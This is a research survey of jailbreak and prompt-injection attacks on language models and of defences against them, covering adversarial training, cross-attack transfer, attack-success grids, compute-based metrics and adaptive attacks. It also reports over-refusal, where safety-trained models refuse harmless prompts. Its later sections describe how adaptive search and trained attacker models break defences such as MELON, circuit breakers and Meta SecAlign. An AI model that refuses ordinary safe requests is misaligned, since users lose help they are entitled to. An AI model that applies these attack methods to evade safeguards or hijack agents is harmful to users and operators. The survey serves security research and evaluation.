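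Some defences transferred impressively to attacks they were not trained on. CAT and LAT did not train on scrambled letters, yet both reduced the success rate of Best-of-N, which scrambles letters, from nearly 100% to zero. Circuit breakers did worst against that attack, although their developers had hoped they would work against any prompt that led to harmful text.

Inpainting is a true held-out test for every defence except DAT, and it broke all of them. For MixAT, the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 15% in the original tests, which did not include Inpainting, to 77%. The requests and the judge also changed, but Inpainting alone accounts for the whole 77%.

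DAT's advantage needs a similar qualification, because the gap between its 36% and MixAT's 77% comes from Inpainting, the one attack that resembles DAT's training data. MixAT did slightly better against GCG and PAIR, and the two were nearly equal against Best-of-N and against plain requests sent 1,000 times. The results were similar on Qwen2.5-14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT and 75% with MixAT, but only Inpainting's success rates differed by more than two points. DAT therefore keeps the robustness that perturbations give and adds robustness to a family of attacks it trained on. These tests don't show that it generalises better than MixAT to attacks that neither was trained on.

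The attacks also got very different numbers of tries. PAIR got 20 steps in a single stream, while Best-of-N got 1,000 variations and Inpainting got 1,024 prompts. Success rates rise with the number of tries, so a low rate for PAIR may partly reflect a short search. Even on the undefended Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded only 30% of the time here, compared with 67.5% in the tests by Dékány and colleagues.

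### Models that cannot refuse

Deciding whether a chatbot has complied requires a judge, and a chatbot can look robust by refusing too much. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids both problems by studying models that score text. These are retrievers and rerankers, which find and order passages for a search query, and reward models, which rate a language model's replies during training. Most of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a worse reply until it scores highest. In *sentence injection*, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up.

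Training on token swaps chosen by gradient, much as in GCG, made the models harder to fool with token swaps. It also made the reward model more resistant to simple character and word changes, such as misspellings, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 73.7%. It gave almost no protection against injected sentences, which succeeded against rerankers 21.1% of the time before training and 21.8% after, and against retrievers 31.2% before and 30.2% after. Training on embedding perturbations hardly helped either. Training on injected sentences cut their success rate to 0.2% for rerankers and 10.2% for retrievers.

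Transfer in the opposite direction, from injected text to token swaps, depended on the model. After training on injected text, the reranker became slightly easier to fool with token swaps, needing 52 edits on average instead of 62. The reward model became harder to fool, needing 142 edits instead of 94, a larger gain than it got from embedding perturbations.

Tamber and colleagues got the broadest protection by combining training on simple edits, token swaps, perturbations and injected text. The combined reward model needed 272 edits on average before a token-swap attack succeeded, slightly more than the 258 for the model trained specifically on token swaps. It also did better than the ordinary reward model when used to train a language model, which learns to exploit its reward model's mistakes during training. The adversarial training had not included this kind of exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B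 models trained with the combined reward model won 46% of comparisons with models trained on the ordinary one and lost 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties.

Combining the methods barely harmed ordinary performance. The reranker's average score on search tests rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. Chatbots may not achieve this, because they have to tell harmful story requests from harmless ones, while a scoring model can learn the clear rule that tampering should not raise a score. The robustness tests also used small models of at most 3 billion parameters. But they show that defences can fail to transfer between attack types even when over-refusal and judge error play no part.

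### Over-refusal and lost ability

A chatbot may resist new attacks only because training made it refuse more prompts of every kind. This may well be true of CHASE's defender, which refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, though none of the ordinary Alpaca prompts.

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals are mostly of fiction and role-play, which attackers also favour. Some of the results support this, as the defender answered 96% of questions about public figures but only 16% of questions about the private details of fictional characters. But it also answered only 24% of prompts with figurative language and 44% of those with homonyms, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Neither kind of prompt needs any fiction, so the model seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts with alarming words as well as those involving stories.

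The defender trained on PAIR's prompts went through the same pipeline, and its scores barely fell on most other attacks, so refusal training alone does not produce CHASE's results. But Markasserithodi and colleagues report XSTest results only for the defender trained on learned rewrites. If the PAIR-trained defender answered many more of the safe prompts, part of the gap between 9% and 51% would come from general caution.

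A loss of ability could also lower the scores, because a model that writes worse answers also writes less convincing harmful ones. MT-Bench is a test in which a judge model rates replies to open-ended questions out of 10. CHASE's defender scored 5.50 on it, down from 7.42, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. On the TAP prompts it did not refuse, the defender averaged about 0.65 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the original model. That drop could mean that the defender was withholding harmful content, or only that it had become less capable.

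The MixAT experiments give the best evidence that over-refusal does not fully explain the gains in robustness. After persuasion training, Zephyr answered 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, almost as many as before, yet TAP's success rate had fallen from 85% to 5%. When MixAT also perturbed a persuasive rewrite in every batch, GCG's success rate fell from 55% to 2.5%, and the model still answered 93.6% of the safe prompts. Dékány and colleagues also trained the default version three times with different random seeds. The three models answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the safe prompts, but each complied with 12.5% of harmful requests under at least one of the two attacks tested, PAIR and GCG. If refusing more made the models robust, the one that refused the most safe prompts should have been the hardest to attack successfully.

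Hu and colleagues controlled for the same problem differently, by adjusting two models to comply equally often. One was trained on the 16 best diffusion-written prompts for each behaviour, and the other on the 16 worst. The model trained on the best prompts resisted Inpainting on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. Caution therefore cannot explain that difference, though it could still explain any robustness to other families of attack.

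The confound remains in other experiments. R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the safe prompts in tests by Dékány and colleagues. MixAT answered 40% to 47% on Llama-3 and both Qwen models, so the encouraging results on Zephyr may not apply to them. DAT answered about 46% on both of its models, no better than CAT on Llama-3. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, only circuit breakers, whose training included XSTest, still answered safe prompts at the original rate.

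Besides causing over-refusal, adversarial training can make a model's answers worse. Mazeika and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2, against 6.5 for a different model built on the same base, and concluded that R2D2 had kept its general performance. Dékány and colleagues measured a larger drop, from 6.1 for Zephyr to 5.0 for R2D2. They found that MixAT lowered Zephyr's score less, to 5.4, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 7.3 to 5.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 8.5 to 6.2. The MixAT models lost about two points at most on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which suggests that they kept their knowledge but got worse at writing answers. Answers can get worse even if the model doesn't refuse more or become more robust. After persuasion training, Qwen2.5-32B still answered 92% of the safe prompts, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.5 to 7.2, and at least one attack still succeeded on every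 harmful request.

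## Comparisons of many models under many attacks

Controlled experiments on transfer usually cover only a few models. Researchers can cover more with a grid, in which they run every attack in a set against every model and record a success rate for each pair. The results show whether models that resist one attack also tend to resist others. If they do, testing a model with a single attack gives a reasonable indication of how well it resists the rest.

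Nobody can tell from a grid of attack success rates alone why the models differ. Models from different companies differ in size, training data, safety training and any filters around them, and any of these could explain a gap in success rates. If two attacks rank the models in the same order, that doesn't prove that training against one protects against the other. The orders might match because some developers did more safety training of every kind.

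The usual measure of agreement between two attacks' rankings of the models is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### The HarmBench grid

Mazeika and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in 2024, with 18 attacks and 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every open model was vulnerable to at least one attack. No attack succeeded on more than 5% of requests to Claude 2 or Claude 2.1, but these models faced only half of the text attacks, because the others need access to a model's weights or output probabilities.

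Attack success rates were similar for small and large models of the same family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but differed greatly between families. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter much more than model size.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. The average success rate was lowest on OpenAI's o1-mini (17%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (24%), and ranged from 35% to 62% on the other seven.

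Even the strongest models were seriously vulnerable to some attacks. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task such as completing code, succeeded on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini and 79.5% of those to Claude 3.7. It never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, but ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over a conversation, succeeded on 73% of requests to that model.

Xu, Hu and colleagues also measured how concentrated each attack's success was. If αᵢ is its success rate on model i, the concentration index is

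$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. An index of 0.16 corresponds to an attack that works equally well on about six models and never on the others. The index doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds overall, so one that works on 1% of requests against every model also scores 0.1.

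The table shows seven of the attacks. For the transfer column, the researchers built prompts on four models and tried them on three others. The table also gives the average number of tokens used for each request to Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Average success | Concentration index | Success after transfer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 67% | 0.12 | 32% | 5,700 |
| ActorBreaker | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 82,000 |
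| LLM-Adaptive | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 444,000 |
| CodeAttacker | 55% | 0.11 | 18% | 900 |
| PAIR | 50% | 0.12 | 28% | 74,000 |
| PAP | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 14,000 |
| Best-of-N | 18% | 0.16 | 4% | 29,000 |

Attacks that use more tokens do not always work better. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed code template, succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 57.5% of requests. LLM-Adaptive, which uses a model's output probabilities to improve a prompt, reached 97% but used 500 times as many tokens. It failed completely on Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0. Closed systems often hide the probabilities it needs, so these failures may partly reflect limited access rather than robustness.

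Some attacks succeeded more often after transfer than on the model they were built for. PAIR's success rate after transfer was 1.34 times its original rate on average. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the first model is better defended than the second. For example, a prompt that fails on Claude may still work on a model with weaker defences.

Newer models might look robust only because their developers trained on HarmBench. To test this, Xu, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on it. Average attack success rates fell by 28 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26 on a new set of requests, but stayed well above those of o1-mini and Claude 3.7. The effect on HarmBench varied widely between attacks. On Qwen, the success rate of GPTFuzzer, which mutates handwritten templates, fell from 87.5% to 6%, while PAIR's went from 51% to 50%. The rate for CipherChat,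 which writes requests in cipher, rose from 14% to 38%.

The five existing defences in the study also performed unevenly. Circuit breakers prevented 97% of otherwise successful DrAttack jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B but only 23% on Mistral-7B. Hidden State Guard, which reads a model's internal vectors and blocks suspicious prompts, stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful jailbreaks from 11 of the 13 attacks, but fewer than half of those from the other two, ActorBreaker and an attack that translates requests.

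Small differences in this grid mean little, because the paper reports some pairings of attack and model twice, with different results. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds on 18.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 in one place and 37% in another.

### Rankings that change with the test

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They sent each model 50 prompts from each of five families. Obfuscation, such as ciphers and altered spelling, produced at least partly harmful replies 62% of the time, but fully harmful ones only 7% of the time. Hypothetical framing produced at least partly harmful replies 53% of the time, role-play 14%, and plain requests and commands to ignore safety instructions about 8% each.

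Larger models tended to be more robust (ρ = −0.64 between size and attack success rate), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the study can't rule out a real effect of size. The models also came from five developers, which makes this weaker evidence about size than HarmBench's comparisons within model families.

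The ranking of the models depended on how attack success was measured. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate, 40.8%, when a simple rule checked for refusal phrases, but the second lowest, 18.4%, when another model judged the content. The rule had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes and counted them as successful attacks. Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable when judged by the other model, at 62%.

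How many attempts an attack gets, and how they are arranged, can also change its ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing these reversed the order of DeepInception and an attack that rewrites requests. Because of differences like these, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies the whole evaluation procedure, so that later results have a fixed point of comparison.

Results also vary with the code used to run the attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into programs for a shared test system. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, but differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models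 and found that, even with the same requests and judge, different models were weak to different attacks.

### Computation needed to break a model

Most grids give each attack a fixed number of steps, although one step of GCG takes far more computation than trying a handwritten template. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measure the computation an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the requests. Let R(λ) be the share of requests that it breaks within λ steps, and C(λ) the average computation per request up to that point. The measure is

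$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

Suppose each step of an attack uses 10 units, and the attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after one step, 45% after two and 55% after three. Every request gets the first step, 70% need a second and 55% need a third. The attack first passes 50% at the third step, so C@0.5 is the average use per request up to that point, which is 10 + 7 + 5.5 = 22.5 units. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within its budget of ten steps, C@0.5 is infinite.

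The compute counts, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), include the target model, any attacker model and the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG, PAIR and JailBroken. JailBroken picks at random from eight handwritten framings and encodings. The table gives C@0.5 on HarmBench, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
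| Tulu 3, after SFT | Never (31%) | Never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Tulu 3's developers released the same 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of training, so its robustness can be compared between stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check. All three attacks were least successful after SFT and became more successful after each later stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included too few attacks and that the last stage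 gave too little weight to refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training made PAIR succeed less often and need more computation, and slightly increased the computation JailBroken needed. But it made the model easier to break with GCG. On JailbreakBench, GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original model, but reached it against the safety-trained one at 233 TFLOPs. Protection also varied by subject. JailBroken needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests.

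Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to training on natural-language attacks, which would not have prepared the model for gibberish. The safety-trained model may instead be more willing to answer requests that are almost plain. The GCG searches ran for only ten steps, which can change at most ten of the suffix's 20 tokens, so at least half of the suffix was still the original filler. The PAIR results fit this explanation, since the original model was more robust than the safety-trained one at low budgets, when PAIR had barely altered the request.

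For the same reason, "never" in the table means only that GCG did not reach 50% in ten steps. With 128 candidates per step, it tested 1,280 suffixes, about 0.5% of the number in a standard run.

The absolute compute figures are doubtful as well. A single GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 200 TFLOPs or more by the paper's formula and text lengths, yet the paper reports 59 TFLOPs for breaking the base Tulu model. Comparisons would be less affected if every figure contained the same error. PAIR's success rates may also be too high, because the judge saw the rewritten prompt and not the original request. One of the paper's examples of success started as a request about pirated files and ended with advice on downloading open-source software.

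Larger models can seem more resistant to an attack partly because each step of the attack takes more compute on them. GCG's C@0.5 was 20 times higher for the 7B version of Qwen2.5 than for the 0.5B version, while JailBroken's was only 2.8 times higher. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that need a lot of compute. But by their formula, one GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, so additional steps account for only a fourfold increase. The compute for a JailBroken step hardly changes with size, because the judge uses most of it. GCG's success rate did fall more than JailBroken's on the larger model (from 99% to 73%, compared with 99% to 94%), so size still protected somewhat more against GCG.

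Developers may find dollar costs easier to interpret. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a prompt that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They assembled 1,000 prompts at random from a pool of 67 known techniques. Finding one that met the threshold cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the prompts met it on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor did any of 500 prompts that experts assembled from the same pool. The test excluded adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's replies, so such attacks might still succeed against those two models.

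### Do different attacks rank models alike?

The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published success rates. The last column leaves out the models at one extreme: the three Llama 2 models in HarmBench, the three most robust models in *SoK*, and the two easiest to break in *Risk Under Pressure*.

| Grid | Attacks compared | All models | Without the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 19 open models | PAIR and TAP | 0.78 | 0.63 |
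| HarmBench, 19 open models | GCG and PAIR | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| *SoK*, 10 models | Average of all 78 pairs of attacks | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| *Risk Under Pressure*, 9 models | GCG and PAIR | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| *Risk Under Pressure*, 9 models | PAIR and JailBroken | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| *Risk Under Pressure*, 9 models | GCG and JailBroken | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Rankings under different attacks correlate, but much of the agreement comes from a few unusually strong or weak models. Leaving out extremes tends to lower any correlation, and the remaining groups are small, so the last column is only a rough guide. With the extremes left out in HarmBench, the rankings under PAIR and TAP, two closely related attacks, still agreed fairly well, while those under GCG and PAIR no longer did. A model's rank can also differ widely between attacks, as with R2D2, which was the most robust of the 19 models against GCG but only 14th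 against TAP.

JailBroken's results agree closely with those of both other attacks in *Risk Under Pressure*, which is an exception to this pattern. This may be partly because ten steps give any attack little time to move far from the plain request, so the results of all three partly reflect how readily a model complies with the plain request itself.

The highest correlation is between attacks that use the same components. Timm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert-guided prompts on Grok and Gemini, across five subjects for each model. By contrast, Niloy and Rahaman's results show a correlation of only 0.11 between hypothetical framing and obfuscation. Of their seven models, Llama-3-8B was the most robust against hypothetical framing but the second most vulnerable to obfuscation. However, success rates for obfuscation ranged only from 56%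 to 72%, with 50 prompts per model, so much of the obfuscation ranking could be due to chance.

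## Renewed attacks on published defences

A grid runs the same attacks at the same settings on every model, but an attacker who wants to beat a particular defence would study it and adapt. To measure how much adapting helps, researchers take a published defence with a low reported attack success rate, let an attacker adapt to it with a large budget, and compare the new rate with the old one. If the new rate is high, the original test overstated the protection. A low new rate is less conclusive, because somebody may still find a better attack.

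Athalye and colleagues attacked published defences for image classifiers in 2018, and defences for language models have fared no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues attacked eight published defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, with a success rate above 50% against each.

### A better-tuned attack on circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal vectors when it starts to write something harmful. Their developers reported that an embedding-space attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low because the test did not limit how far the attack's vectors could move, and in other fields an attack with that much freedom should always succeed.

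They made three changes to the attack:

- **Optimiser.** The original attack used plain gradient descent and was very sensitive to the step size. They switched to the signed update that Schwinn had used in earlier embedding attacks.
- **Starting point.** The original vectors began as a row of x's, and the model often gave the agreeable opening and then continued with more x's. They started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead.
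- **Number of replies.** They sampled a reply after every five steps, 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3, and the third raised both to 100%. The first two added no computation, so an attack could succeed on about half of the requests with no more computation than the original used. Schwinn and Geisler had not tuned any settings. They read 20 of the successful replies on each model and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, though other replies to the same request were harmful.

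The same attack succeeded on every request to Llama 2, Vicuna and an undefended Mistral model, so it is too strong to show whether circuit breakers help against a weaker attacker. Schwinn and Geisler concede that the access it requires is unrealistic for closed models, and they recommend it mainly as a sanity check. But the developers of circuit breakers had claimed robustness against it.

### One loop for every kind of attack

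In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published renewed attacks on 12 defences, nearly all of them using ordinary text. The study later appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. They used existing attack ideas and described them all as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
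4. Update the search so that the next proposals build on them.

The table shows how the three automated attacks carry out these steps. Human contestants, who also took part, follow the same loop by hand.

| Attack | Propose | Score | Select and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG's token swaps | Loss on a target text | Keep the best suffix |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a prompt, then revises it over five rounds | Probability of a target text, in some cases combined with a judge's score | Train the attacker model with GRPO on 32 such sessions per request |
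| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new versions of earlier attempts | A second model's rating from 1 to 10, plus the system's replies | Store the best candidates of different kinds and draw on them in the next round |

The researchers adapted the attacks to each defence. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence, and they wrote a new scoring function for each defence. When a filter guarded the model, the search attack received the filter's confidence as well as its decision.

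The search attack's success against MELON, one of the defences, came mostly from feedback and persistence, and less from information about the defence's design. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If both runs lead to the same action, that action probably came from instructions hidden in the data, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design. With full information, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

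### Results for the twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues sorted the defences into four classes:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model's weights.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that look for attacks.
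- **Secret knowledge.** MELON and Data Sentinel rely on something that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings using data that contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. The search attack could use up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. The table covers seven of the eight defences, and Meta SecAlign follows. "Stored attack" is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

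| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
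| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, so the model would have appeared completely secure in a static evaluation. But the search attack succeeded on three quarters of the scenarios when the model had no added defence. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it.

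The paper's summary is harsher on the defences than some of its results justify. It reports that stored attacks on the two simplest prompting defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with more than 95% for the search attack. But the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, and the same stored attack succeeded 28% of the time on Gemini. The paper also states that prompting defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop could be chance, because results vary a lot between runs and the search was run only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

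Two of the remaining defences failed just as clearly. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack got past RPO on 98% of requests, and the gradient attack did so on 96%. Data Sentinel gives a detector a secret key to repeat, and treats the input as an attack if the detector fails to. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check every time and made the model do a different task from the one assigned. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

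These figures can't be used to rank all 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark from its original paper, so they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. Most of the evidence also concerns prompt injection, since only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks.

The study left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. Hidden instructions can't change that plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but they show that the failure of these 12 defences does not mean every defence must fail.

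### The defences that rely on training

StruQ and Meta SecAlign both train a model on examples of prompt injection in the hope that it will resist new ones, which makes them the most relevant defences to cross-attack transfer. In the test of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase, and it succeeded in every case. Most of its prompts were worded like instructions from the system.

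The originally reported success rate of AgentDojo's stored attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. This case also has a control, because Nasr and colleagues attacked both Meta SecAlign and Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was fine-tuned from.

| Model | Stored attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
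| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

By this measure, training cut the success of stored attacks by 86% and that of the search attack by 4%. The typical successful search took 2.6 times as many queries after training, but that was still only 37. Meta SecAlign was trained on simpler tasks without tools, so its robustness had to carry over to a new setting as well as to new attacks.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. It used ordinary text, so the objection to feeding in vectors does not apply. However, its score depended on the model's output probabilities, which gave it an advantage over most users of a closed model.

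Nasr and colleagues treat circuit breakers as a defence trained on adversarial examples, but the method trains the model on harmful text without using an attacker. Its failure is therefore weak evidence on whether training on one attack protects against another. It is better evidence against the developers' argument that harmful output produces similar internal vectors whatever prompt led to it.

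The paper compares all three failures to those of early image defences that trained on fixed or weak attacks instead of optimising new ones throughout. Of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel comes closest to the stronger approach because its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective, but it still failed. The study did not include CAT or LAT, which search for new perturbations throughout training.

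### A trained attacker against circuit breakers, LAT and CAT

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* fills that gap with IHO, an attack that trains an attacker model using only a judge's scores for the target's replies. The table gives success rates on the 60 requests used in training. Each attack had 512 tries per request at test time, and a reply counted as a success only if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.8.

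| Model | GCG | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 53% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit breakers with a filter | – | 3% | 7% | 13% | 35% |
| LAT | 10% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% |
| CAT | 2% | 0% | 42% | 12% | 57% |

The protection that a defence appears to give depends heavily on the attack. It can be expressed as the share of an attack's successes that the defence removes:

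$$1-\frac{\text{ASR with the defence}}{\text{ASR without it}}$$

CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 0.53 to 0.02, or by 96%, but reduced IHO's only from 0.73 to 0.57, or by 22%. GCG went from succeeding on 32 requests to 1, and IHO from 44 to 34. A developer who tested CAT only with GCG and Best-of-N would have concluded that it stopped nearly all attacks.

There is some doubt about the CAT figures because the paper describes CAT as an addition to Llama-3-8B but lists a CAT version of Llama-2-7B among its models. If the researchers attacked the Llama-2 version, the comparison mixes the effect of CAT with the difference between two base models. The LAT figures don't have this problem and show the same pattern, with a reduction of 81% against GCG and 25% against IHO. For circuit breakers, the reductions are 100% and 15%.

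IHO starts from Inpainting and then trains the attacker, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the training adds. IHO's success rate was 15 points higher than Inpainting's on the undefended model, 30 points higher on circuit breakers, 38 on LAT and 45 on CAT. These defences had stopped most of the untrained attacker's prompts, but many other prompts still worked, and training helped the attacker find them.

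IHO had one advantage in this comparison, because its training used about 1,500 replies per request on top of the 512 tries that every attack received. Inpainting might also have done better with four times as many tries. But extra tries on the same requests can't fully explain the difference. On 40 requests left out of training, IHO succeeded on 72% with circuit breakers, 45% with LAT and 53% with CAT, compared with 23% to 25% for Inpainting.

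The measured protection also depends on the threshold for counting a reply as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, IHO succeeded on every request to every model in the table, while CAT still reduced GCG's success rate from 87% to 5%. The lower threshold counts more replies that are only mildly harmful or that the judge has misclassified, but the gap between the two attacks remains.

### A test through a commercial API

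Most attackers of commercial systems see only text and face filters they know nothing about. To test IHO under those conditions, its developers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model, through its provider's paid interface, where a separate content classifier rejected some of their requests. Each attack had 128 tries per request.

An IHO attacker trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained only on the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%. Inpainting reached 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 22.5%. IHO stayed well ahead after human labelling corrected for the judge's errors. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used 40 requests, in which case the two IHO attackers differed by only three. The results still show that an attacker can train entirely on a freely available model and then break a filtered commercial one.

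The result may not extend to the best-defended systems, since a related model, GLM-5.3, was among the easiest to attack in another study, on prompt injection. IHO's developers originally planned to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing, and they decided against attacking Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Account suspensions are also a defence, though laboratory tests usually omit them. They matter most against attacks that need thousands of queries to the target and least against attackers trained against other models.

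### How much an attacker should be allowed to spend

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computation. They test whether each defence works, and state explicitly that they are not measuring how hard it is to break. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* says their attacks need an unrealistic amount of computation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues object on principle that attack success rate ignores effort. In their example, a model that complies with a harmful request at once and one that complies only on the tenth attempt both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break. Security engineers have long measured this effort, which they call the *work factor*, because real attackers have limited resources and weigh the effort of an attack against what they could gain. On this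 view, a defence succeeds if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth, even if it can be broken.

Nasr and colleagues anticipate this argument. Security tests have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. The researchers accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if current technology can't supply that much. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

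The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company that wants to deter casual misuse can reasonably care about how much effort an attack takes, but a defence that delays an attacker by a day gives little protection against someone seeking help with a weapon. Once someone shares a successful prompt, it may also work for other people, so attackers may need to do the work of finding it only once.

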